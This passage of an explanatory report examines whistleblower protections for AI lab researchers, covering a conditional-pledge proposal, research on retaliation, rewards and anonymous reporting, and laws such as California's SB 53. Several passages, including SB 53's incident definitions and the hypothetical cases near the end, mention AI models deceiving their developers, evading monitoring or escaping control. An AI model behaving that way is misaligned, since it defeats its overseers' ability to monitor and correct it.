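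The LessWrong proposal would be more fragile because every company has to reach N. If N were 50 and three companies had 27, 98 and 125 pledgers, nobody would stop work, even though 250 people had offered to. The proposed companies included xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter, which asked for much less. The condition is strict because researchers may refuse to stop if they think a rival will overtake them. One commenter on the proposal estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders.

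Secrecy is also hard to guarantee. The organisers would have to check that each pledger really worked at a frontier developer without alerting the employer, and the proposal's author doubted that anyone could verify a work email address without risk. Someone would have to hold a list of people prepared to walk out. If it leaked early, the pledgers would be exposed to their employers before enough people had joined.

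Even a pledge that worked perfectly would not remove all the risks to researchers. A company would find it harder to fire 500 researchers than one, but it could still fire some of them. According to the proposal, a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, a common US work visa, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Others could not afford several months without pay. Some pledgers might also back out, and the pledge would be very hard to enforce.

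The proposal was to begin with a survey asking lab employees which version of the pledge they would sign, if any. The survey would be useful even if nobody built the website. If 5 percent of staff would stop work when 50 colleagues did, and 30 percent would do so when 500 did, many of them are waiting for one another. If the share stayed near 5 percent however many colleagues joined, most staff either disagree with stopping or face consequences that wider participation would not reduce.

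Researchers would commit to less by signing a conditional letter than by joining a conditional strike. They could sign a specific criticism of their employer that the organisers would publish only with at least 100 names. Organisers who collect signatures privately before a launch already offer something similar, but early signers have to trust them to wait for enough support. A stated minimum would let each signer decide in advance how many co-signers she needed.

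## What research finds about whistleblower protections

Whistleblower protections aim to help someone who reports alone, by forbidding retaliation, paying for information or keeping the reporter's name secret. Unlike people who sign a letter together, a lone reporter can't share the risk of punishment. Researchers have tested these protections mainly in cases of fraud, harassment and workplace injury, where a court or regulator can often decide afterwards whether a complaint was justified. Many safety disputes at AI labs concern forecasts of what lawful conduct will lead to, which are harder to check.

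A rise in complaints can mean that employers are behaving worse or that employees are less afraid to complain. The better studies use changes in the law to tell these apart, as Sockin and colleagues did with NDAs.

### The cost of losing a job

Unemployment benefits reduce the income a whistleblower loses if her employer fires her, though they don't prevent the firing. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in benefits to study how the expected cost of retaliation affects reporting. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints probably had merit.

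The increase in complaints and penalties came mainly from firms with weak internal controls and poor relations with employees, where retaliation is more likely. Governments that raise benefits may also enforce safety rules more strictly, which could itself produce an increase, but fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than a general change in enforcement would.

Cutting unemployment benefits seems to have the opposite effect. In 2013 North Carolina reduced its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 to 20 weeks, which halved the most a worker could collect to about $7,000. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines how the cut affected harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

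Dahl and Knepper could not count the incidents that victims kept to themselves, so they looked at the share of charges that the agency found to have merit. Suppose 40 employees would normally file charges, ten with strong cases and 30 with weaker ones. If half of the 30 decide that filing is no longer worth the risk of dismissal, the share with merit rises from 25 to 40 percent, even though the harassment hasn't changed. After North Carolina cut benefits, the share rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30 percent, compared with other states. Dahl and Knepper infer that more victims kept quiet, which is correct only if the cut did not also make the harassment more severe.

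This kind of selection would be especially harmful at an AI lab, because early warnings about a model tend to rest on weaker evidence. A researcher with one worrying graph would give up sooner than a colleague who could prove that a manager had falsified a test. Managers would hear fewer concerns, most of them well founded, and might not realise they were missing the early ones.

The dollar amounts in this research are much smaller than what an AI lab researcher could lose. Even North Carolina's old maximum unemployment benefit of about $14,000 would replace only 1.4 percent of $1 million in unvested equity.

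### Laws against retaliation

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. State courts limited this power by recognising a "public policy exception". From 1973 it protected workers who claimed compensation for injuries, and from 1981 it also protected whistleblowers. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

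Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared injury rates in states that adopted this protection with rates in states that had not yet done so. Adoption reduced injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13 percent, starting the following year and lasting several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules. They estimate that the spread of the protection explains about 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994.

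Laws passed by state legislatures had less effect. Laws protecting whistleblowers may have reduced injuries, but the result depended on the method of calculation. Laws protecting compensation claims had no detectable effect. The laws helped more where employers faced larger penalties for breaking them. Under the courts' exception, a dismissed employee could sue for punitive damages as well as lost pay. The federal workplace safety law also forbids retaliation, but an employer who breaks that rule pays no fine.

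This is some of the best evidence that protection from retaliation prevents harm as well as producing complaints. But the protection may work partly through compensation claims, which raise an employer's insurance premiums. A researcher's report that a model deceives its testers doesn't raise an AI company's premiums in this way. The reduction in injuries was also larger at unionised employers, where workers had help in using their rights, and most researchers at American AI labs have no union.

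People also have to know about a protection before it can influence them. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that a regulator will investigate.

Employees who sue may find it very hard to win. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the legal scholar Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Government investigators ruled for the employee 3.6 percent of the time, and administrative judges did so in 6.5 percent of appeals. Many employees lost because they missed a short deadline or because the Act did not cover their employer or the conduct they reported.

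A win rate leaves out employees who settled, and some of those who lost may have had weak cases. Moberly's figures are also almost twenty years old. Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days in 2010, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that a whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then show that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. The ruling was "a game changer for whistleblowers", according to one of the firm's lawyers, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Denver office.

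Even after the ruling, Trevor Murray does not have a secure victory. UBS dismissed him in 2012, and in 2025 an appeals court again set aside the verdict he had won, this time because of the judge's instructions to the jury. If an AI researcher's case took that long, several generations of models might be released before it ended.

The rule in *Murray* would shift much of the burden of proof to the company in disputes like the one over OpenAI's firings, but only if a whistleblower law covers the researcher's report. A researcher who warns that next year's model may be dangerous is not alleging fraud, and the company may not be breaking any law by training it.

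Judges' sympathies may matter too. Research by Leora Eisenstadt and Jennifer Pacella, described in Temple University's *The Whistleblower Perception Problem in Judicial Imagination and Treatment*, found that courts praise people who report financial fraud as protectors of the public but treat those who report discrimination with scepticism. They attribute this more to judges' attitudes than to the statutes. AI researchers could present themselves as protecting the public, but a judge might see their complaint as a disagreement between experts about how to run a company.

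### Paying for information

Some American laws pay whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined 5,138 such lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. In that period, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised the likely payments in their regions, for example by allowing whistleblowers to claim more than the damages in their original complaint. The number of lawsuits in those regions then rose by 6.9 percent relative to other regions.

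Rewards do not seem to have attracted more baseless claims or led more employees to go to the government without first telling their company, the two effects that critics expect. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer on the average investigation, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. Employees were no less likely to have raised the matter internally before suing. The study could not cover problems that employees reported internally and never took to court, so it may have missed a change among employees whose managers listened.

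Rewards may also deter misconduct. According to Chicago Booth, the accounting researcher Heemin Lee found that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act made accounting fraud about 7 percent less likely, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme had a similar effect. That programme also protects whistleblowers from retaliation, so the payments alone may not explain its effect.

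Whistleblowers' later careers went better than the immediate retaliation would suggest. Dey and her colleagues found professional profiles for 89 of them, who took an average of 1.1 years to find another job. For 52 percent, the new job was at least as good as the old one. A larger comparison with similar colleagues estimated the lasting loss of income at 7 to 9 percent. That comparison used the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so it would miss pay cuts that did not cause people to move.

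In a large economy, an accountant or nurse can move to another employer or industry, and 35 percent of the 89 changed industry for their next job. A specialist in the largest AI models who changed industry would lose the access her research depends on, even if she earned just as much.

Rewards are also a poor fit for most AI safety concerns, which don't involve stolen money that could be recovered and shared with the whistleblower. More than half of the lawsuits in the study concerned the US health department, and most of the others also involved payments from public funds. An AI company that falsified safety tests to win a government contract might have to repay the government, and a researcher who reported it could be entitled to a share. If the company honestly reported poor test results and released the model anyway, there would be no money to recover and so no reward.

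### Money and public approval

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can measure what people would report without waiting for real misconduct. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, recruited 471 participants at a Californian university and divided them into members of the public and small firms, each with a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by breaking the rules, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public about $1.

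Before learning what the manager had done, each employee decided whether to report any rule-breaking. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. The researchers varied three conditions. Some employees would receive $5 for reporting, which turned the cost into a gain. Some knew that members of the public could send them a smiling or frowning face. And in some sessions the public knew that the manager's conduct harmed them, while in others only the firms knew. The percentages of employees willing to report were:

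| | Public unaware of the harm | Public aware of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no faces | 19% | 23% |
| Reward only | 59% | 21% |
| Faces only | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and faces | 40% | 57% |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the one in which the public knew of the harm but could not respond. Butler and his co-authors suggest that payment may have weakened people's moral reasons for reporting in that case, although they did not design the experiment to test this.

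On average, the prospect of being judged by the public reduced reporting by about 15 percentage points when the public could not see the harm, and raised it by about 16 points when they could. Employees seem to have expected strangers to see them as disloyal in the first case and public-spirited in the second. Paying whistleblowers did not reduce the benefit of public approval, though the researchers had thought it might.

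The groups had 20 to 34 employees each, so the individual percentages are rough. The sums were also tiny, and both the rule-breaking and the harm were certain. AI safety disagreements usually resemble the hidden condition, because the public cannot see a flaw in an unreleased model, so a researcher might be more willing to report one if she could avoid publicity. When the harm is plain, as after an event like the Hugging Face break-in, public attention might encourage reporting instead. However, co-workers could not send faces in the experiment, and most researchers probably care more about their team's opinion than a stranger's.

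A field experiment gives another reason for caution about paying people to report colleagues. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. When employees had seen examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, offering money reduced reporting. Fiorin attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. A safety researcher might feel the same about being paid to report a friend who had approved a flawed test, though less so about being paid to report a board decision.

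Very large rewards could also make managers more secretive. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Zheng, who argues that when rewards rise too high, employees no longer receive the information they would need to report a problem. AI companies already restrict access to sensitive projects, and large rewards could give them another reason to do so.

### An award compared with lost equity

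Dey and her colleagues estimated that someone who files a False Claims Act lawsuit receives an average of about $140,000. They multiplied an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a typical share of 20 percent. Most people who file get nothing, and those who succeed wait an average of four years for the money. The expected reward is nearly three years' pay for a typical employee, but they doubted it was enough to attract senior managers, who filed only about 4 percent of the lawsuits.

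Researchers at frontier developers are paid more like those managers. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $400,000 a year and has $2 million in unvested equity. She reports a concern, loses her job and spends 1.1 years out of work, the average gap in the study. She then finds a job with the same salary but no equity. Before tax, and assuming the share price doesn't change, she has lost $440,000 in salary and $2 million in equity, or $2.44 million in total.

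If a court awards her the missing salary, she recovers 18 percent of her loss. Twice the missing salary would be $880,000, or 36 percent. If she had a one-in-four chance of winning that larger sum, her expected recovery would be $220,000, or 9 percent of her loss, before legal fees. Doubling the salary award would help her less than a rule that counted unvested equity as lost pay.

A reward would have to be unusually large to offset her loss. With the same chance of settlement and 20 percent share as in the False Claims Act estimate, the average settlement would have to be about $66 million for her expected reward to equal the $2.44 million she would lose. Many researchers would lose less, and reporting does not always lead to dismissal. If she thought there was a 10 percent chance of dismissal, her expected loss would be $244,000 and the average settlement would need to be only $6.6 million.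 Protection that makes dismissal less likely can therefore be worth more to her than a generous award afterwards.

### Why more internal reports can be a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 public US companies, using data from NAVEX, which runs hotlines and reporting websites for employers. Companies whose employees used these systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. An increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over three years.

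The number of reports a company receives depends on both how many problems it has and how willing its employees are to report them. Suppose Company A has 100 problems and its employees report 20 percent of them, while Company B has 60 and its employees report half. Company B receives 30 reports and Company A only 20. If managers fix every reported problem, Company A is left with 80 problems and Company B with 30. Stubben and Welch made the same point in an earlier article, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, by comparing companies to families in which teenagers do or do not talk about their troubles at dinner.

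The study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-managed companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, its measure of hotline use included how much information employees gave and how often managers followed up, as well as the number of calls, so a company that merely installed a hotline might see no benefit.

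Dey and her colleagues read the court complaints of 897 employees who had reported fraud internally before suing. By the employees' accounts, the company ignored the issue in 60 percent of cases and opened an investigation in only 6 percent. The sample consists mostly of cases where internal reporting failed, because employees whose company fixed the problem had little reason to sue.

Experiments also suggest that reporting channels need to be backed by sanctions for misconduct. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), reporting systems deterred misconduct when punishment was severe and certain, but misconduct spread quickly where people had no system or did not use it. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described an experiment in which explicit promises not to retaliate made people less willing to report, perhaps because the promises reminded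 them that retaliation was possible.

An AI company can punish someone for falsifying a test, but punishment is the wrong response to a colleague who honestly thinks a model is safe. If a researcher reports a concern about that colleague's judgment, a useful reply would be another test, a delay or a written explanation of why managers disagree with the report. Milliken's interviews suggest that people who expect no such reply will stop reporting even if they don't fear retaliation.

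Report counts also vary too much by chance to be a good way to judge a small team. At a rate of 1.5 reports per 100 employees each year, a company of 4,000 would receive about 60 reports, but a safety team of 100 would make only one or two. Even if nothing discouraged its members, the team would make no reports in about 22 percent of years, assuming reports are independent of one another. Managers would learn more from checking whether the team's known disagreements ever reached someone who could delay a launch.

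Lawsuits and fines are a poor measure of success at a lab, too. Employees and customers can sue over harassment or false accounts soon after the event, but a company could neglect a serious flaw in its models for years without anybody suing.

### Anonymous reports

Many hotlines accept anonymous reports, but some of these may replace reports that people would otherwise have made under their own names. In an experiment with business students, *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (Kaplan and Schultz, 2007) found that offering an anonymous channel made participants less willing to use channels that would identify them. A company that counted only its anonymous reports would therefore overestimate how many additional reports the channel had produced. If the company later closed the anonymous channel, however, some of the people who had switched to it might be too frightened to report at all.

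Employees who go to court rarely seem to have used a hotline. Among the fraud whistleblowers who first reported internally, hotlines accounted for 2 to 4 percent of reports, while 38 percent went to a direct supervisor. Dey and her colleagues suggest that companies may have resolved many hotline reports before anyone sued. They also cite a 2020 study by Eugene Soltes, who found obstacles to reporting at 20 percent of 250 firms, including wrong telephone numbers and broken websites.

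Anonymity can also weaken the response to a report. James Hunton and Jacob Rose (2011) asked experienced company directors to assess a whistleblower's allegation. The directors found it less credible, and assigned fewer resources to investigate it, when the source was anonymous. Some of that caution is reasonable, because an investigator cannot easily judge an unknown person's expertise or motives, or ask them for a missing document. A system that lets the investigator and the whistleblower exchange messages without revealing the whistleblower's name would solve part of this problem.

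U4, an anti-corruption research centre, lists breaches of anonymity among the common failures of internal reporting systems. At an AI lab, the content of a report may reveal who wrote it even if the system works perfectly. Suppose a report describes a test result that only eight people have seen. If three of them have raised similar worries before, a manager might suspect that one of them wrote it and come to distrust all three. The reporter could reduce that risk by leaving out the date, the name of the model and the exact result, but the investigator may then be unable to find the test.

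## Whistleblower laws that cover AI company staff

Whether a whistleblower law protects a safety researcher depends on her job, what she believes is wrong and whom she tells. California is the only American state with a law in force specifically for staff of frontier developers. Illinois has enacted a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York dropped its version, and a federal bill has been before Congress since 2025.

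### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it concerns the safety documents that frontier developers must publish, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The chapter covers a company once it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Employees of a covered company can also report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models.

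The chapter protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests models for deception should qualify, but an engineer who works on training speed and notices a danger probably does not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

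A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

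- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This threshold excludes a great deal of harm. If a flaw let criminals steal $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate attacks, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. The statute sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so a researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of catastrophe may stay quiet because she cannot be sure a court would consider it material.

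Reporting a violation of SB 53 can be easier than reporting a danger. The law requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a bioweapons test before each release and managers skip the test, a covered employee can report that without showing that anyone was likely to die. But companies write their own frameworks, and employees have fewer violations to report when a framework is vague.

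The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies and the public send incident reports there. It also omits journalists, outside evaluators and every other private party.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents these disclosures. An exit agreement like OpenAI's from 2024 would be unlawful if it stopped a covered employee from contacting the attorney general. It could still forbid her to criticise the company in a newspaper, because the law has no general ban on non-disparagement clauses.

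Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or in writing once a year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the rest of the law but praises this requirement because employees need reminding of what they are allowed to do.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and at least once a quarter it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any the report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter standard, so an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry can use the channel but may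 lack protection if the company identifies her.

An employee who sues must show that her protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The court can also issue a temporary order during the case, for example to stop a dismissal, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

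California judges must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding on a temporary order, but only after an individual employee has brought a case. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the US Supreme Court refused to let activists sue over a chilling effect alone.

SB 53 has no formula for compensating lost pay or equity. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million apply when a developer fails to provide required documents, makes false statements, fails to report incidents or violates its own safety framework, but not when it retaliates against a whistleblower.

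### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code applies to employees throughout California, including engineers whom SB 53 does not cover. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for much of a safety team. It also protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and it forbids employers from punishing someone for a report made in a previous job.

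Under section 1102.5, the employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. The section does not cover a danger that breaks no law, however serious it is. SB 53 is a state law, so the section protects the engineer for reporting a violation of it.

Trade secrets are a further difficulty, because the section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. A researcher who gave the attorney general the design of an unreleased model along with her complaint might lose its protection. SB 53 has no such exception. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability for giving trade secrets to an official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not forbid their employer to fire them.

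An employer that violates section 1102.5 owes damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee. An employee at a frontier developer who lost $1 million in equity would depend almost entirely on the damages, because the penalty would cover at most 1 percent of the loss. The California Supreme Court settled the burden of proof in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in January 2022, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth. The court confirmed the same two-step test that SB 53 now uses.

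### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without any protections for employees. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed a section protecting employees and contractors who reported safety concerns, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an earlier amendment. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such section and gives individuals no right to sue over violations.

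New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not involve a violation of the law or threaten a minimum number of people. Former employees and independent contractors have the same protection. The law defines retaliation to include harming a former employee's future job prospects and threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities. Both provisions could matter to a foreign researcher in a small field.

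An employee normally has to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. A court can reinstate her and compensate her for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which might include equity. It can add punitive damages if the employer's violation was wilful. But if her case had no basis, the court can order her to pay the employer's legal fees, which may discourage people with weak evidence.

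Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law largely copies the rules in California's SB 53 on who is covered, what they must believe to be protected and how the anonymous reporting channel works. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports, but it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary orders, and it creates no right to sue. An employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to use Illinois's general Whistleblower Act.

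That act already protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith, even if no law has been broken. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois is an exception, as is New York, the only one Sayidali and colleagues name.

Two provisions of the Illinois Whistleblower Act might cover disclosures outside the company and the government. An employee may report to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with her employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the report. An evaluator under contract to a laboratory could fit this description. From January 2027, the act will also forbid retaliation for disclosing a violation of SB 315 in good faith. This new clause does not list permitted recipients, so a researcher could argue that it protects her when she talks to a journalist.

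Lawmakers may have forgotten to restrict the recipients. They seem to have made at least one other drafting mistake, because the provision that keeps employees' reports out of public records refers to reports made under Section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. The new clause will have limited use at first, since companies do not have to publish safety frameworks under SB 315 until 2028.

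### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act's own rules.

A report must concern a breach, which the directive defines to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as unlawful conduct. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored a serious danger could therefore be breaking EU law, even if the same conduct would be legal in most American states.

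European workers can also go to the press in some circumstances. The directive protects a worker who does so if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. A confidentiality agreement cannot take these rights away. If she shows she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove it acted for other, justified reasons.

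A researcher employed in San Francisco probably could not use the EU directive, because she would have to sue under a member state's national law. The directive does not apply in Britain, so Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on a British law.

### Federal law in the United States

Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for labour matters. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes some protections. None of these proposals appears to have become law. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

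The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report inside the company or to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the remedies as reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for damages. Employers could not use contracts or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away.

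A federal rule already restricts what companies can put in their contracts. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 over its separation agreements.

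One of the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024 said the contracts sent the message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company.

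Securities law can help a researcher only if her concern involves investors. She could go to the SEC if her company told investors that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed, but she would probably have nothing to report to the SEC if the company disclosed the failure and released the model anyway. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect staff of publicly traded AI companies who report violations of SEC rules, though the same limit applies.

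### Four acts compared

Each entry in the table applies to an employee who meets that law's other conditions, such as having a covered job and a reasonable belief. "Yes" means the law forbids retaliation for that act.

| Law and its status in December 2026 | Warning a manager | Reporting to a state attorney general | Sharing a document with an outside evaluator | Speaking to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
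| California SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California section 1102.5 (in force) | Yes, about a violation of law | Yes, about a violation of law, with an exception for trade secrets | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | No | No |
| New York section 740 (in force) | Yes | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 with the Whistleblower Act (new rules from January 2027) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the evaluator has a contract with the company or the document shows a violation of SB 315 | Possibly, about a violation of SB 315 |
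| EU directive applied to the AI Act (since August 2026) | Yes, about a breach | Yes, for the equivalent EU or national authority | Probably not | Yes, in limited circumstances |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would be yes | Probably would be yes | Would be no | Would be no |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (in force) | No, it protects contact with the SEC only | No | No | No |

Even laws that protect warnings to a manager don't cover most of what safety researchers say at work. In California, a researcher who tells her manager that a test was too short is protected only if she has reasonable cause to think the short test broke a law or created a catastrophic danger. Putting that belief in writing would strengthen her position, but it would turn an ordinary technical disagreement into an accusation, which many people would rather avoid.

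Sending a document to the attorney general is safer for a researcher than sending it to an evaluator, although an evaluator may understand it better. Suppose a covered researcher has a graph suggesting that a model may be able to escape its developer's control. If she has reasonable cause to believe that this creates a catastrophic danger, California law protects her when she sends the graph to the attorney general. The law does not protect her when she sends it to a technical expert at a nonprofit to ask whether her worry is justified.

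### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. They worked on the kinds of risk that SB 53 addresses, so they were probably covered employees. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, wrote that California whistleblower law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not those to "private third parties or the press".

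Korbak says that talking to the evaluator METR was his job. If so, he had a good argument that he had done nothing wrong, but the law generally lets an employer dismiss an at-will employee even for doing what a manager approved. The general whistleblower law protects reports that are part of someone's duties, but only if they go to certain recipients, and METR is not one of them.

The three might have a stronger claim based on what they told their managers. Suppose one of them had reasonable cause to believe that a new design would let a dangerous model escape human control, and warned a manager about it. If he showed that this warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information. If the company fired him only for contacting METR, he would probably lose under SB 53, even if the contact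 was useful.

### Whether the law should protect disclosures to outsiders

Bullock also thinks the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures like those OpenAI alleged, though he withheld judgement on whether the firings were right. Bullock and Arnold had earlier argued in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that a law should limit who can receive protected disclosures, because if it were too broad, a disgruntled employee could take valuable technical secrets to a competitor and claim to be a whistleblower. They favoured the federal bill partly because it protects only reports made to appropriate officials or inside the company.

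Their argument is stronger in AI than in many industries because someone who receives the design of a powerful model, or a description of how to defeat its safeguards, could do serious damage with it. Even an honest outside group may have weak computer security. A broad right of disclosure could also lead companies to share less with their safety researchers.

Supporters of wider protection argue that a company may create serious risks without breaking any law, and Bullock and Arnold agree on this point. They compare AI with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when it was unclear whether its practices were legal. Courts did not settle the status of its successors until 2005. Federal employees can already report substantial and specific dangers without identifying a violation, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions, so a similar rule for AI staff would not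 be a radical change.

Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases it with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. In June 2025, they doubted that the law would protect an employee who reported those results to the government.

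SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. The damage in the example is far below $1 billion, so the employee might not be able to show a catastrophic risk unless the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But if a large developer had lied about following its own safety framework, she could report the lie as a violation. If it had honestly announced that it was releasing the model despite the results, and its framework allowed this, SB 53 would probably not protect her, though New York's Section 740 might.

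This argument supports protecting reports about more kinds of concern, but it does not by itself justify protecting reports to more recipients. A law could let employees report any serious danger but only to a government office. The case for protecting reports to outsiders depends on whether officials can understand the reports and are willing to act on them. A state attorney general's office may employ few people who can interpret a test of model deception, while METR specialises in such tests.

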